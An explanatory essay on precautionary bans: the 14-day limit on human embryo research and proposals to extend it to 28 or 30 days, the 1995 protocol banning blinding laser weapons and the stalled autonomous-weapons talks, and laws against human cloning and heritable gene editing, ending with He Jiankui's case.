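In May 2016 two teams published a way to grow human embryos in the lab up to the 14-day limit. Magdalena Zernicka-Goetz led one team at Cambridge, and Ali Brivanlou led the other at Rockefeller University in New York. They let embryos donated by IVF patients attach to the bottom of a dish. In the womb an embryo of this age burrows into the lining, and biologists had thought it might need signals from the mother to develop further. In the dish the embryos organised several of their early tissues without those signals. The teams stopped after 12 or 13 days.

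The guidelines that stopped the American team probably worked because scientists had agreed with them for decades and knew that breaking them would make a law more likely. The experiments don't show whether the embryos could have lived much longer. But in 2019 two teams in China kept monkey embryos alive in a dish until day 20, which makes it likely that someone could by then have kept human embryos alive past day 14.

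The limit also affects work that stays within it. PET, which wants the limit changed, says that researchers avoid projects that come close to 14 days because permission and funding for them are harder to get. So the rule now stops research that some scientists want to do and probably could do.

### From 14 days to 30

Some scientists began asking for a longer limit almost at once. In December 2016 a meeting in London discussed raising it to 28 days, according to Prospect's *Should the 14-day limit on embryo research be extended?*.

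The 28-day figure comes from a gap in what scientists can observe. They can study younger embryos in the laboratory and, from about day 28, tissue from miscarriages. Between those points they rely on animals and an old American collection of preserved embryos. Several defects of the heart, brain and spine begin in this period. Greely would therefore base the limit on when research needs laboratory embryos, which he thinks is during the first four or five weeks, rather than on when an embryo acquires some new moral importance.

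Warnock opposed extending the limit in 2017, although scientists had persuaded her that even two or three more days would teach them a lot. Opponents had always predicted that scientists would ignore any limit once it got in their way, and she feared that a quick extension would seem to prove them right and put the whole Act at risk. She also wanted researchers to make full use of the days up to 14 first. The Nuffield workshop reached a similar view, finding no scientific case yet that was likely to persuade Parliament.

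The ISSCR acted first, in 2021, when it took growing embryos past 14 days off its list of prohibited activities, as BBC Science Focus' *Public supports 14-day embryo research limit extension* reports. It wanted public support and specialist review before any such research went ahead, but it did not set a new limit. The lack of a limit worried Marcy Darnovsky of the Center for Genetics and Society, an American group critical of such research. She also told the Los Angeles Times, for *Change may allow scientists to grow human embryos longer* (2021), that the scientific case was still lacking, because an embryo in a dish might reveal little about miscarriage.

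The society's decision changed no national law, but it mattered in places such as the United States, where guidelines were the main restraint on privately funded work. A professional society can relax a guideline at one meeting, whereas changing Britain's limit requires an Act of Parliament.

Two official bodies then recommended a 28-day limit. The Health Council of the Netherlands, which advises the Dutch government, did so in 2023, according to *Human embryo research*, an article by the law firm Bristows. The HFEA, which enforces the 14-day limit in Britain, asked Parliament for the same change in November 2024. PET's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days* reports that the HFEA's chief executive, Peter Thompson, announced the recommendation at PET's annual conference. He said that research past 14 days could provide valuable information, and that the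 HFEA's recommendations would help Britain remain a country where scientific innovation could flourish.

On 8 December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026), an independent British body, went slightly further and recommended a maximum of 30 days. The extra time would let researchers study early organ formation and the closure of the neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord. The council hopes this research will improve IVF, reduce miscarriages and increase understanding of developmental conditions.

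Anyone who wanted to go past day 14 would have to justify a particular number of days, up to 30, and the HFEA would make that number a condition of the licence. The HFEA would have to judge whether the science justified, say, 21 days, but an inspector could then enforce that limit by counting. Parliament would keep control of the outer limit.

The council had commissioned a public dialogue, which Sciencewise's *14-day Rule for Human Embryo Research* (2025) describes. In one part, 129 people from 21 community groups joined discussions. In the other, about 100 people broadly reflecting the British population met six times in early 2026 and heard from specialists in science, law, ethics and faith. Most wanted a fixed legal limit, though they disagreed about where to set it. They also thought research should never reach the point where an embryo could feel pain.

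The organisers did not ask participants to vote on the options, as the campaign group Right to Life UK stressed in a statement that appears in LifeNews' *UK Scientists Want to Kill Unborn Babies With Beating Hearts* (2026). The group added that many participants thought the existing limit helped people to trust the science. It also pointed to an earlier HFEA consultation, in which 4,563 members of the public answered a question about making such limits easier to change and 97 per cent of them opposed it.

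That figure is weak evidence of national opinion, because people chose whether to reply and campaigners can encourage their supporters to reply. PET cites polls in which opinion favoured an extension, including one by YouGov for the BBC in 2017. The dialogue used a more balanced group than the consultation, but its participants did not vote, so it cannot establish that the public supports 30 days.

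Right to Life UK also objects that the heart has begun to beat and the brain to form by day 28. This objection is stronger for people who think a developing human body matters morally in itself than for people who care about suffering. Scientists who argue that foetal pain starts early usually put its start at about 12 weeks, far later than 30 days. But extending the limit would remove the margin that the present limit leaves before the first nervous tissue forms.

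None of these recommendations has changed British law. The limit of 1990 still applies in full, and ministers cannot extend it by regulation.

### Whether scientists gave anything up

Anna Smajdor, a professor of practical ethics at the University of Oslo, responded to the Nuffield proposal by questioning whether the limit had ever been a moral constraint. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, she pointed out that it hardly restricted scientists when Parliament adopted it, and that they began asking for an extension once they could nearly reach it. She suggested that it was perhaps only "a pragmatic symbol of what the public would accept".

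She is also sceptical about the promised benefits. Scientists once told the public that embryonic stem cells would cure all kinds of diseases, and those claims now look exaggerated. The people promising better IVF and fewer miscarriages would gain most directly from a longer limit.

Matthews and colleagues agree with part of this. They write that supporters of research lost little by accepting the limit, while people who wanted a complete ban gave up their main demand. The limit became a real compromise only when scientists could grow embryos for 14 days. David Jones, a bioethicist who contributed to the Nuffield discussions, is among those who see a slippery slope in the demand to remove a limit as soon as it begins to restrict research.

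Defenders reply that the limit was meant to make research acceptable. Lancaster University's *Is it time to revisit the 14-day rule?* says it allowed science to progress while reassuring opponents that research would stop somewhere. The alternative in 1985 was Powell's ban, which had won its first vote by a wide margin. The 1990 compromise gave British scientists a stable legal basis for their work, and Franklin credits the system with supporting later advances in fields such as cloning and stem cells.

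This reply explains why scientists accepted the limit, but it does not quite answer Smajdor, because it describes what they gained. A better answer is that the limit was only part of the bargain. From the start, the Act also required researchers to get a licence for every project, admit inspectors and use embryos only for approved purposes, none of which any law had required before. Researchers also stopped their experiments at the limit once it began to restrict them.

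Smajdor is right about the years before 2016, when the limit restricted almost no research. It has held for the ten years since, while scientists and official bodies argued through public channels for changing it. This is good evidence that people will obey a rule they adopted when it was easy to follow, but weaker evidence that the rule will last, since the regulator and a leading ethics body now both want to replace it. Norah Fogarty, an embryo researcher at King's College London, supports the 30-day limit but says that society, not science, should decide whether to change the rule.

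### Embryo models

Scientists can now make embryo models, which are structures that resemble embryos, without using an egg or a sperm. They take stem cells that can turn into many kinds of tissue and grow them in conditions that let the cells assemble themselves. In 2023 Jacob Hanna's team at the Weizmann Institute in Israel reported a model that looked much like a 14-day human embryo. No one has shown that a human embryo model could develop into a baby. Researchers value the models partly because they can make many of them, whereas real embryos have to be donated by patients.

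The 1990 Act originally defined an embryo in terms of completed fertilisation. That wording caused trouble over cloning, and in 2008 Parliament replaced it with a broader definition. But the new definition still covers only "a live human embryo" and does not specify how closely an embryo model must resemble one to count. The government could extend the Act by regulation to other structures containing human DNA.

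Counting days does not work well for models either. The Act counts from the day when the process of creating the embryo begins, but a model can skip the first stages of development. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a model that imitates the formation of the three layers in less than 14 days, without ever forming a primitive streak. They date the formation of these layers in a real embryo to about day 17. The model's makers could obey both parts of the limit and still study a stage that the limit forbids them to study in real embryos.

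Australia's regulator decided that one type of embryo model was legally an embryo, so researchers needed a licence to make it. Britain has relied on a voluntary code since 2024. Under the code, a committee reviews each project and its proposed time limit, and nobody may put a model into a womb. The ISSCR tightened its guidelines in 2025 and now also prohibits growing a model to the point where it might survive as a baby.

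The Nuffield Council wants a law that clearly separates embryo models from embryos. PET's *Futureproofing ethical SCBEM innovation* explains that the law would ban transferring a model into a woman or an animal, and would prevent scientists from developing models that could feel pain or have any awareness, if that became possible. France may also change its rules on embryos and models when it next revises its bioethics law, according to *Embryo research and stem cells in France* (Willows, 2026).

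The more closely a model resembles an embryo, the more useful it becomes and the stronger the case for treating it as one. *What are the morally relevant features of stem-cell-based embryo models?* (Starr, 2026), by the biologist Naomi Moris and colleagues, proposes an ethical framework for this research. A rule based on morally relevant features could cover a model regardless of how it was made. But an inspector can easily check whether someone has put a model into a womb, and would find it much harder to check whether a cluster of cells could feel pain.

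## The ban on blinding laser weapons

On 13 October 1995 a diplomatic conference in Vienna banned the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently. The 14-day limit had at first barred embryologists from something they could not yet do, but this ban applied to armies whose weapons were nearly ready. A Chinese company was advertising one such laser, and six weeks before the ban the US Army had ordered fifty of another.

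The ban on blinding laser weapons was the first since 1868 to prohibit a weapon before its use in battle, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996). In 1868, a conference in St Petersburg renounced exploding bullets lighter than 400 grams. Russia, whose army had developed such a bullet, proposed the ban. The reasoning, according to *Blinding Laser Weapons* (Peters, 1996), was that the only legitimate aim in war is to weaken the enemy's forces, and disabling soldiers is enough for that. A weapon that makes their wounds worse for no further advantage therefore causes unnecessary suffering. Campaigners against blinding lasers relied on the same principle.

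### From science fiction to the arms fair

Armies began using lasers in the 1960s to measure the distance to a target, and later used them to mark targets for guided bombs. The eye focuses visible and near-infrared light onto the retina, so even a low-energy beam can burn it in a fraction of a second. Binoculars make the injury worse because they collect more of the beam.

According to Mines Action Canada's *Lessons from Protocol IV on Blinding Laser Weapons* (2014), Sweden raised the danger of blinding lasers at expert conferences in the mid-1970s but won little support. In 1986 Sweden and Switzerland asked an international Red Cross conference to declare that using lasers against people was illegal. A few states with an interest in such weapons objected. Most other states had never heard of them and thought they were science fiction.

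The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, then held four expert meetings between 1989 and 1991. Specialists studied what lasers do to the eye and compared blindness with other war wounds. At the last meeting, 37 officials from 22 countries disagreed about whether existing law prohibited blinding soldiers, but most participants wanted a specific treaty rule.

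Opponents of the ban argued that it was better to blind a soldier than to kill one. Peters replies that rifles and similar weapons kill only about a quarter of the people they injure, so a soldier hit by one would usually be wounded rather than killed. About half of wounded soldiers return to duty within fifty days, but a soldier blinded by a laser never does. An army might also shoot the people it had just blinded.

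In 1993 France requested a review of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different weapons. Governments wanted to strengthen its rules on landmines, but the review also gave the campaign against blinding lasers an opportunity. It left room for a new protocol only because Sweden kept pressing for it. By January 1995, 25 countries supported a ban on blinding lasers. Only the United States opposed any protocol on the subject, but it could probably block one by itself because the conference was likely to require consensus.

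### The Pentagon changes its policy

By some estimates, the United States had spent more than $400 million on laser weapons by 1995 without bringing one fully into service. Its most advanced portable model, the Laser Countermeasure System, fitted on an M16 rifle and was officially meant to find and disable enemy optical equipment. The Army acknowledged that the weapon could burn a retina from 3,000 feet (about 900 metres), according to Human Rights Watch's *Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995).

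In spring 1995 the Chinese company Norinco exhibited a "Portable Laser Disturber" at an arms fair in the Philippines. Its sales leaflet said one major use was to "injure or dizzy" an enemy's eyes. Doswald-Beck, an ICRC lawyer who took part in the negotiations, thinks these products helped the campaign, because many ministries had assumed such weapons were far off.

The ICRC had published a brochure whose cover showed soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War. Medical associations, veterans and organisations for the blind joined its appeal. In May 1995 Human Rights Watch published details of ten American laser programmes, which helped prompt a high-level review at the Pentagon. In July, 51 members of Congress wrote to the defence secretary, William Perry, to support a ban.

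Perry found little enthusiasm for blinding among senior officers. One of his officials, Jan Lodal, said that many people were uncomfortable with it and that it met "no ascertainable military requirements". On 1 September Perry prohibited the use of lasers "specifically designed to cause permanent blindness of unenhanced vision" and supported negotiations for a treaty.

The day before, the Army had awarded a $16.8 million contract for its rifle-mounted laser, of which it planned to buy about 2,500. Human Rights Watch suspected that the Pentagon had worded its new policy to protect this programme, since a weapon officially aimed at optics might not count as one designed to blind. But the Pentagon cancelled the programme on 5 October, during the Vienna talks. The cancellation is the best evidence that the ban was binding, because the Army could have used the weapon and was already paying for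 it.

### The text of Protocol IV

Landmines took up most of the conference, so the committee on lasers had only four half-day sessions. It produced four short articles.

Article 1 bans the use of laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness. The American delegation said this covered any weapon with blinding as one of its functions, but the French understood "specifically" to mean "exclusively". Under the French interpretation, a manufacturer could have escaped the ban by giving the weapon a second purpose. The ICRC persuaded delegates to write the American meaning into the text, which now covers weapons designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions".

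The same article forbids states to transfer such weapons to anyone. Austria pressed for this because a state that had joined might otherwise supply them to one that had not. Ten states also wanted to ban production. Four states objected that this would require verification, which there was no time to negotiate, so a state may still build and stockpile the weapons.

Article 2 requires states to take "all feasible precautions" against permanently blinding people with any laser system, including by training their soldiers. An earlier draft would instead have prohibited blinding as a method of warfare. Britain and the United States feared that soldiers who accidentally blinded someone with a laser range-finder could face war-crimes charges. Germany replied that the conference should worry about victims of blinding, not potential war criminals.

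Article 3 exempts blinding that is an "incidental or collateral effect" of legitimate military use, including use against optical equipment. If a laser aimed at a camera injures someone nearby, the injury is plausibly incidental. But a laser aimed at binoculars burns the eyes behind the lenses, and Doswald-Beck argues that nobody could honestly call that injury incidental. However, Article 1 protects only "unenhanced" vision, meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses.

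Article 4 defines permanent blindness as irreversible, seriously disabling loss of sight, and equates serious disability with vision worse than 20/200. A person at that threshold must stand 20 feet away to see what people with normal sight see from 200. An eye specialist told delegates that this scale measures blur, whereas a laser destroys patches of the retina. Some delegations still insisted on a number to establish whether someone had broken the rule, and one added that its weapons designers needed it.

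| Laser | Position under the protocol |
|---|---|
| Weapon designed to blind the naked eye permanently | Use and transfer banned, production allowed |
| Range-finder or target marker | Lawful, with precautions |
| Dazzler, which aims to overwhelm sight temporarily | Lawful, with precautions |
| Laser aimed at cameras or electronic sensors | Lawful, with precautions |
| Laser aimed at a person using binoculars | Disputed |

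Armies could therefore keep every laser they relied on. According to Human Rights Watch's 2015 memorandum *Precedent for Preemption*, the United States would support a ban only if it did not restrict lasers for targeting, range-finding or countering optical devices. Mines Action Canada credits the ban's narrow scope with winning the support of major military powers.

The European Parliament welcomed the protocol but complained of loopholes. Dazzlers may be one of these loopholes because, as Doswald-Beck points out, a laser that dazzles at one distance will blind at a shorter one.

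### Compliance since 1995

The protocol took effect on 30 July 1998. A copy of the United Nations treaty record, *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, lists 109 parties, including China, Russia and, since 2009, the United States.

No inspector checks compliance with the protocol. Austria proposed a duty to consult about disputes, but the conference ran out of time to consider it. American politicians did some of the enforcement. In November 1995 an Army legal memorandum claimed that states had not agreed to outlaw blinding an individual soldier. Two members of Congress protested, and Perry rejected the claim. He added that the Pentagon would not spend money developing weapons it was not allowed to use, although the protocol permits development.

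American prototypes of blinding lasers existed and Norinco had a weapon to sell, so Human Rights Watch put it too strongly when it wrote in 2015 that nobody had ever produced such lasers. It also wrote that nobody had used them in armed conflict. There is some doubt about that for the period before the ban, because American military intelligence had thought it "highly probable" that lasers injured eyes in the Iran–Iraq war of the 1980s.

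There is no well-established case of a state using a banned laser in war since the protocol took effect. In 2018 the United States accused China of shining lasers at its aircraft near Djibouti and causing minor eye injuries to two airmen. In 2023 the Philippine coast guard said that a Chinese ship had temporarily blinded some of its crew with a laser. China rejected both accusations. Even if the accusations are true, the incidents probably did not breach the protocol, because the injuries were not permanent and the countries were not at war.

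### Autonomous weapons in the same forum

An autonomous weapon identifies, selects and attacks targets without human intervention. States began discussing such weapons under the same convention in 2013, and campaigners soon cited the laser ban as a precedent. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) repeated the call for a treaty just before the convention's latest review conference.

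That conference ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, from the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, counted 98 states that supported such a treaty or were open to it. But the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, and the United States and Russia were among those opposed. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law was enough. The conference instead asked a group of government experts to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

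The different military value of the two weapons explains much of the contrast. In 1995, Human Rights Watch interviewed people who worked on American lasers and concluded that the weapons had very limited uses. A laser needs a clear line of sight, and its operator cannot easily tell whether it has hit anyone. Guided weapons were usually more useful. A ban also protected advanced armies, whose soldiers depend on optical equipment. The US Marine Corps feared that enemy lasers would make it dangerous to look through binoculars or range-finders. As with the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit, the major powers gave up a weapon they could do without.

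Autonomous weapons may be far more valuable than blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch wants them banned partly because they could revolutionise warfare, but the same prediction could persuade a general to build them. Human Rights Watch also warns that they will be cheap and will spread to armed groups and repressive governments. The ICRC made a similar argument about lasers, which seems to have helped secure the 1995 ban. Despite the warning, neither the United States nor Russia has yet accepted a binding treaty on autonomous weapons.

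Blinding lasers were also easier to define than autonomous weapons, though the difference is smaller than it looks. A laser weapon and a range-finder can have similar technical specifications, so the protocol distinguishes them by what their designers intended. That is harder to check than the 400-gram limit of 1868, which an inspector could verify with a scale. Delegates agreed on the definition in ten days, largely because the Pentagon had already written most of the wording. Autonomous weapons are a broader class, and a software change might remove the need for human approval without changing how a weapon looks. That would make a treaty harder to draft and enforce. But in November 2026 the United States and Russia opposed even starting formal treaty negotiations, so the lack of a good definition was not the only obstacle.

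Horror at blinding helped the campaign against lasers. It gave the ICRC its photograph and made officials uncomfortable with a weapon they were about to buy. Landmines also caused horrific injuries and attracted much more public attention, but the talks on them broke down at the same Vienna conference that banned blinding lasers. A revised mine protocol followed in May 1996, but it let armies keep using undetectable mines for a grace period that could exceed ten years, according to Goldblat's *Land-mines and blinding laser weapons*. Armies already owned mines and considered them useful.

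Revulsion was therefore not enough to overcome a strong military interest, though it was probably decisive against a weapon of doubtful value. Campaigners against autonomous weapons have a harder task, because major armies want the technology and its victims would mostly die from ordinary bullets and explosives. They object to letting a machine decide whom to kill, which is harder to show in a photograph than a distinctive injury.

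## Bans on human cloning and on editing the genes of future children

Since the 1990s many countries have forbidden scientists to create certain kinds of people, partly for those people's own sake. A clone would have the same genes as someone else, living or dead. A gene-edited child would carry genetic changes made in an embryo, egg or sperm, and could pass them on. No such people existed when the first bans passed, whereas the soldiers protected by the laser ban already did. No one is known to have cloned a person since, but in 2018 a scientist in China announced the birth of gene-edited twins, although the rules there forbade creating such children.

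### Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, took up the idea of a treaty on biology and medicine in 1990. Its ministers adopted the text in November 1996 and opened it for signature in Oviedo, Spain, in April 1997. Article 13 allows changes to the human genome only to prevent, diagnose or treat disease, and only if the aim is not to change the genes of any descendants.

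Doctors who alter cells in a patient's blood or liver affect only that patient. Altering an egg, a sperm or an early embryo changes the germline, the cells through which people pass on their genes, so every later generation may inherit the change. In 1996 nobody could alter the genes of a human embryo with any precision. Guttinger (2017) explains in *Trust in Science* that the gene therapy of the time mostly used viruses that inserted DNA at more or less random places. It could add genes but not delete or replace them.

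The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention for the protection of Human Rights* (1997) says the convention protects individuals, society and the human species. The "ultimate fear" behind Article 13 was that someone would design people, or whole groups, with chosen characteristics. The report barely discusses whether an edited child would be healthy, although that later became the main objection.

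Article 13 is less clear than a limit counted in days because it depends on the aim of an intervention. A doctor could argue that the purpose of editing an embryo was to cure the child it would become, and that any change passed on to grandchildren was a side effect. In *Human germline editing is not prohibited by the Oviedo Convention* (2019), Beriain, Armaza and Sánchez argued that the convention does not ban such editing. The convention provides for periodic re-examination, and a committee reviewed Article 13 between 2020 and 2022. It kept the wording but added, in the Council of Europe's *Conclusions of the re-examination process of Article 13* (2022), that nobody may use an edited embryo, egg or sperm to have a child. Research on embryos that will never enter a womb is allowed if an ethics or regulatory body approves it.

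The convention took effect in 1999 and binds only the states that ratify it. Germany and Britain never joined, but their own laws prohibit heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *European Convention Continues to Ban Germline Editing*.

### Dolly and the protocol of 1998

In February 1997 scientists in Scotland announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from a cell of an adult ewe. They removed the nucleus, which holds nearly all of a cell's genes, from an unfertilised egg and replaced it with the nucleus of the adult cell. The egg then developed as if a sperm had fertilised it. Dolly was the only lamb to survive from the 277 eggs the team reconstructed this way.

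The Council of Europe's *Additional Protocol to the Convention for the Protection of Human Rights* (1998) bans any attempt to create a human being who is genetically identical to another, "whether living or dead". Its preamble acknowledges that human cloning "may become a technical possibility", so the drafters knew they were acting in advance. They defined genetic identity as sharing the same genes in the nucleus. A clone also inherits a few genes from outside the egg's nucleus, so without this definition a scientist could have argued that a clone was not genetically identical to the original.

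The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Additional Protocol* (1998) gives two main reasons for the ban. The first is that cloning treats the child as an instrument of someone else's plans. The second is that chance probably leaves people freer than a genetic make-up someone else has fixed, so everyone has an interest in keeping the "essentially random nature" of their genes. Identical twins complicate this second argument, because they share their genes and are no less free than anyone else. The report is careful not to disparage twins, and objects to a third party choosing a person's genes in advance.

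Nineteen countries signed the protocol on the first day, according to Hansard (1999). None of them had a human cloning industry. Britain could not sign because it had not joined the parent convention, which forbids creating embryos for research, a practice British law allowed.

### Britain's emergency law of 2001

Parliament had already tried to ban cloning in the 1990 Act on embryos. Legislators expected cloners to replace the nucleus of a cell in an embryo, and the Act prohibited that. The Scottish team used an egg instead. BioNews' *Never mind the law on cloning* points out that the prohibition therefore did not cover the method that worked.

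The government thought the Act also prevented the cloning of babies by requiring a licence from the embryo regulator, the HFEA, which would never grant one for that purpose. But the Act defined an embryo as one "where fertilisation is complete", and cloning involves no fertilisation. Lawyers advised the government in 1997 that a court would follow the Act's purpose despite this wording. Others, including a former attorney-general, warned that the Act did not cover clones.

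The ProLife Alliance, a group opposed to abortion and embryo research, took the government to court to stop research on cloned embryos, arguing that Parliament had never provided for it. On 15 November 2001 the High Court agreed that cloned embryos fell outside the Act. But the ruling immediately left anyone in Britain free to clone a human embryo without a licence, whether for research or to make a baby.

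Ministers normally wait for an appeal, but this time they introduced a bill within a week. It passed its remaining stages in the Lords on 26 November and all its stages in the Commons on 29 November. It became law on 4 December, 19 days after the judgment, according to the Department of Health's explanatory notes on the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* (2001). The Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori had talked of cloning babies, and an American company had just announced that it had made cloned human embryos. The health minister Hazel Blears told the Commons that people from overseas had said they intended to come to Britain to carry out human cloning (Hansard's *Human Reproductive Cloning Bill*).

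Some parliamentarians saw no emergency. The MP Lynne Jones wrote in *Topical Issue, week ending 30 November 2001* that there was "no imminent threat" of cloned embryos or babies. In the Lords, Baroness Knight said "Some sledgehammer, some nut" and complained that Parliament was working flat out to crush one man's ambitions (Hansard (2001)).

The only offence in the *Human Reproductive Cloning Act 2001* is placing in a woman a human embryo "created otherwise than by fertilisation", which carries a maximum sentence of ten years in prison. The drafters avoided the word "cloning" in defining the offence because its meaning could change and because they wanted to cover techniques that scientists still thought impossible. An investigator would need to know only how the embryo had been made and whether it had been placed in a woman.

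This precision left gaps. Members of both Houses pointed out that the law did not stop anyone from putting a cloned embryo into an animal or an artificial womb, or from exporting one to a clinic abroad. Ministers admitted that the bill was not comprehensive. They had deliberately left out research so that scientists could make cloned embryos under licence to study diseases.

On 18 January 2002 the Court of Appeal closed the main gap by unanimously reversing the High Court's ruling (Hansard (2002)). The emergency law had therefore been the only safeguard against cloning for about six weeks, and nobody is known to have tried cloning in that time. The House of Lords, then the highest court, dismissed the ProLife Alliance's challenge in March 2003. Lord Steyn reasoned in *Regina v Secretary of State for Health ex parte Quintavalle* (2003) that judges should generally treat a statute as "always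 speaking" and apply it to present conditions.

The *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 2008* replaced the emergency law and was better designed. It defines the only kind of embryo that anyone may place in a woman, whereas the earlier law described what a cloner might do. The embryo must come from an egg and a sperm produced by ovaries and testes, and nobody may have altered its DNA. This one rule bans both cloning and gene editing, including by methods not yet invented.

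The 2008 Act also lets ministers make an exception for treatments that prevent a mother from passing on faulty mitochondrial genes. Mitochondria, which supply a cell with energy, have their own small set of genes, and faults in these can cause severe disease. Parliament approved regulations for such treatments in 2015. In July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies after a treatment that combines the parents' nuclear genes with a donor's healthy mitochondria.

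### Why the United Nations produced only a declaration

In 2001 France and Germany proposed a treaty against cloning babies. All 191 members of the United Nations agreed with that aim, according to BioNews' *UN sidesteps international cloning ban*, but they did not conclude the treaty.

The talks failed because countries disagreed about research cloning, in which a scientist makes a cloned embryo, takes stem cells from it and destroys it. France and Germany left this out of their proposed ban because they knew a wider one could not win general support. The United States, Costa Rica and more than fifty other countries wanted to ban both kinds of cloning. Belgium led a group of more than twenty countries, including Britain and Japan, that wanted to ban only the birth of clones, as The New Atlantis describes.

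The American delegation argued that a narrow ban would be hard to enforce, because if laboratories could lawfully make cloned embryos, someone could quietly transfer one to a womb (United Nations). This is a reasonable point, but Britain had answered it by making the transfer a crime. The deeper disagreement was moral, because for those who believed that an embryo already had the moral status of a person, a narrow treaty would have let scientists create human beings on condition that they destroyed them.

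In November 2003 the UN's legal committee voted 80 to 79, with 15 abstentions, to suspend talks on a human cloning treaty (Center for Genetics and Society's *Human Cloning, the United Nations, and Beyond* (2003)). A year later the committee gave up on a treaty. On 8 March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The declaration asks states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as" they conflict with human dignity and the protection of human life.

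The United Nations declaration on human cloning settled little. According to the United Nations press release (2005), Britain, China, India and South Korea voted against it and said it would not change their research policies. South Africa abstained, and its delegate said the wording was deliberately ambiguous. Singapore's delegate complained that others had "hijacked" an initiative on which everyone had agreed.

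British legislators had settled on a 14-day limit as a compromise between people who disagreed about embryos. At the UN, opponents of embryo research had less reason to compromise because the ban on cloned babies was so popular. They tried to use that support to win a ban on research too, but the UN adopted neither ban in binding form.

### Why the United States has no cloning statute

Congress split in the same way. After Dolly, scientists testified at congressional hearings that nobody had a good reason to clone a person. Spivak, Cohen and Adashi (2017), in *Germ-Line Gene Editing and Congressional Reaction in Context*, count seven bills in the late 1990s that would have banned human cloning outright, none of which passed.

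Most members of Congress opposed cloning babies, but they disagreed about whether to ban cloning for research as well. The House of Representatives approved a ban on both kinds of cloning in 2001 and again in 2003, but the Senate did not pass it. Senators who supported stem-cell research preferred to ban only the cloning of babies. When the House considered a narrow ban of this kind in 2007, opponents of embryo research helped to defeat it.

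The pressure to compromise was also weak because other rules restricted some cloning. Since 1996 an amendment to the annual budget has barred federal money for creating embryos for research or destroying them, and its definition of embryos includes clones. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical treatments, claimed in 1998 that anyone who wanted to clone a person would need its permission. Spivak and colleagues found that as many as 17 states and Puerto Rico had passed their own bans.

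Nobody has yet seriously tested any of these cloning laws. Few people want a cloned child, and cloning remains dangerous. More people might want gene editing, since it could let parents avoid passing on a disease or choose their children's traits.

### The American budget rider

In 2012 scientists described how to edit DNA with CRISPR–Cas9, a system that bacteria use against viruses. A researcher designs a short piece of RNA that matches the target gene and guides a protein there to cut the DNA. The researcher then uses the cell's repair process to change the sequence. Older editing tools required a new protein for every target, which took far more work. CRISPR sometimes cuts at similar sequences elsewhere, and even a perfect edit may have unexpected effects, because one stretch of DNA can have several functions.

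In spring 2015 a Chinese team reported using CRISPR on human embryos that could not have developed into babies. Shortly before, groups of scientists writing in *Nature* and *Science* had called for a halt to using CRISPR on the germline in patients. They modelled the proposal on the pause that led to Asilomar, and expected to revisit the halt as they learned more about safety.

Guttinger doubts that the model fits. A precautionary ban can end safely only if researchers can study the danger without causing it. Aircraft makers could use empty, parked planes to test whether passengers' phones disturbed the electronics, and biologists in the 1970s could study modified bacteria in sealed laboratories. Scientists can study edited embryos and edited monkeys in the laboratory, but they cannot find out how an edited person will fare at 40 without allowing an edited child to be born and grow up.

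Congress legislated on gene editing while scientists were still discussing it. On 18 December 2015, two weeks after an international summit on the subject in Washington, President Obama signed a budget law containing a gene-editing rider, a provision that legislators attach to a bill they have to pass anyway.

The rider blocks trials by forbidding the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a deliberate heritable change. Before testing a new treatment on people in the United States, a researcher must apply to the FDA, and may normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless it objects. The law treats an application involving such an embryo as never received, so the 30 days never start and the trial cannot lawfully begin. The rider does not restrict privately funded research on embryos that stay in the laboratory.

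The rider also stopped a kind of mitochondrial treatment that Congress had scarcely debated. Britain had approved the treatment that year, and the FDA had been considering it. Spivak and colleagues point out that the rider undermined the FDA's work, and they criticise Congress for cutting short a national conversation. British law could make an exception because the HFEA was able to examine the evidence, which the rider forbids the FDA to do.

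The rider lapses with each budget unless Congress renews it. This sunset clause should force legislators to reconsider the ban every year, but they usually copy such provisions from one budget to the next. A House subcommittee dropped the rider in 2019, but the full committee restored it within weeks, and Congress kept it through the 2026 budget year. It has lasted for more than a decade without a separate vote in both chambers on whether the ban is right.

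### He Jiankui

In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited, and gave them the pseudonyms Lulu and Nana. He had recruited couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not, and injected CRISPR into the women's eggs along with the sperm. He targeted CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. Some people inherit a broken version of the gene and resist infection.

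The girls gained little from the experiment. Clinics can already prevent a father from passing on HIV by washing his sperm. He Jiankui reported that the editing had altered both copies of the gene in one twin but only one copy in the other, which would leave the second twin open to infection. The changes did not match the natural mutation, so nobody knew exactly what they would do. A third edited child, from another couple, was born in 2019.

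In 2003, China's health ministry banned fertility clinics from genetically manipulating embryos for reproduction, but its rules carried no criminal penalty. He Jiankui edited embryos despite the ban. Investigators found that he had forged an ethics approval, and the doctors who transferred the embryos did not know that he had edited them.

In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced He to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan (about $430,000). Two colleagues received shorter sentences. Since no law made embryo editing a crime, the court convicted all three of practising medicine without a licence.

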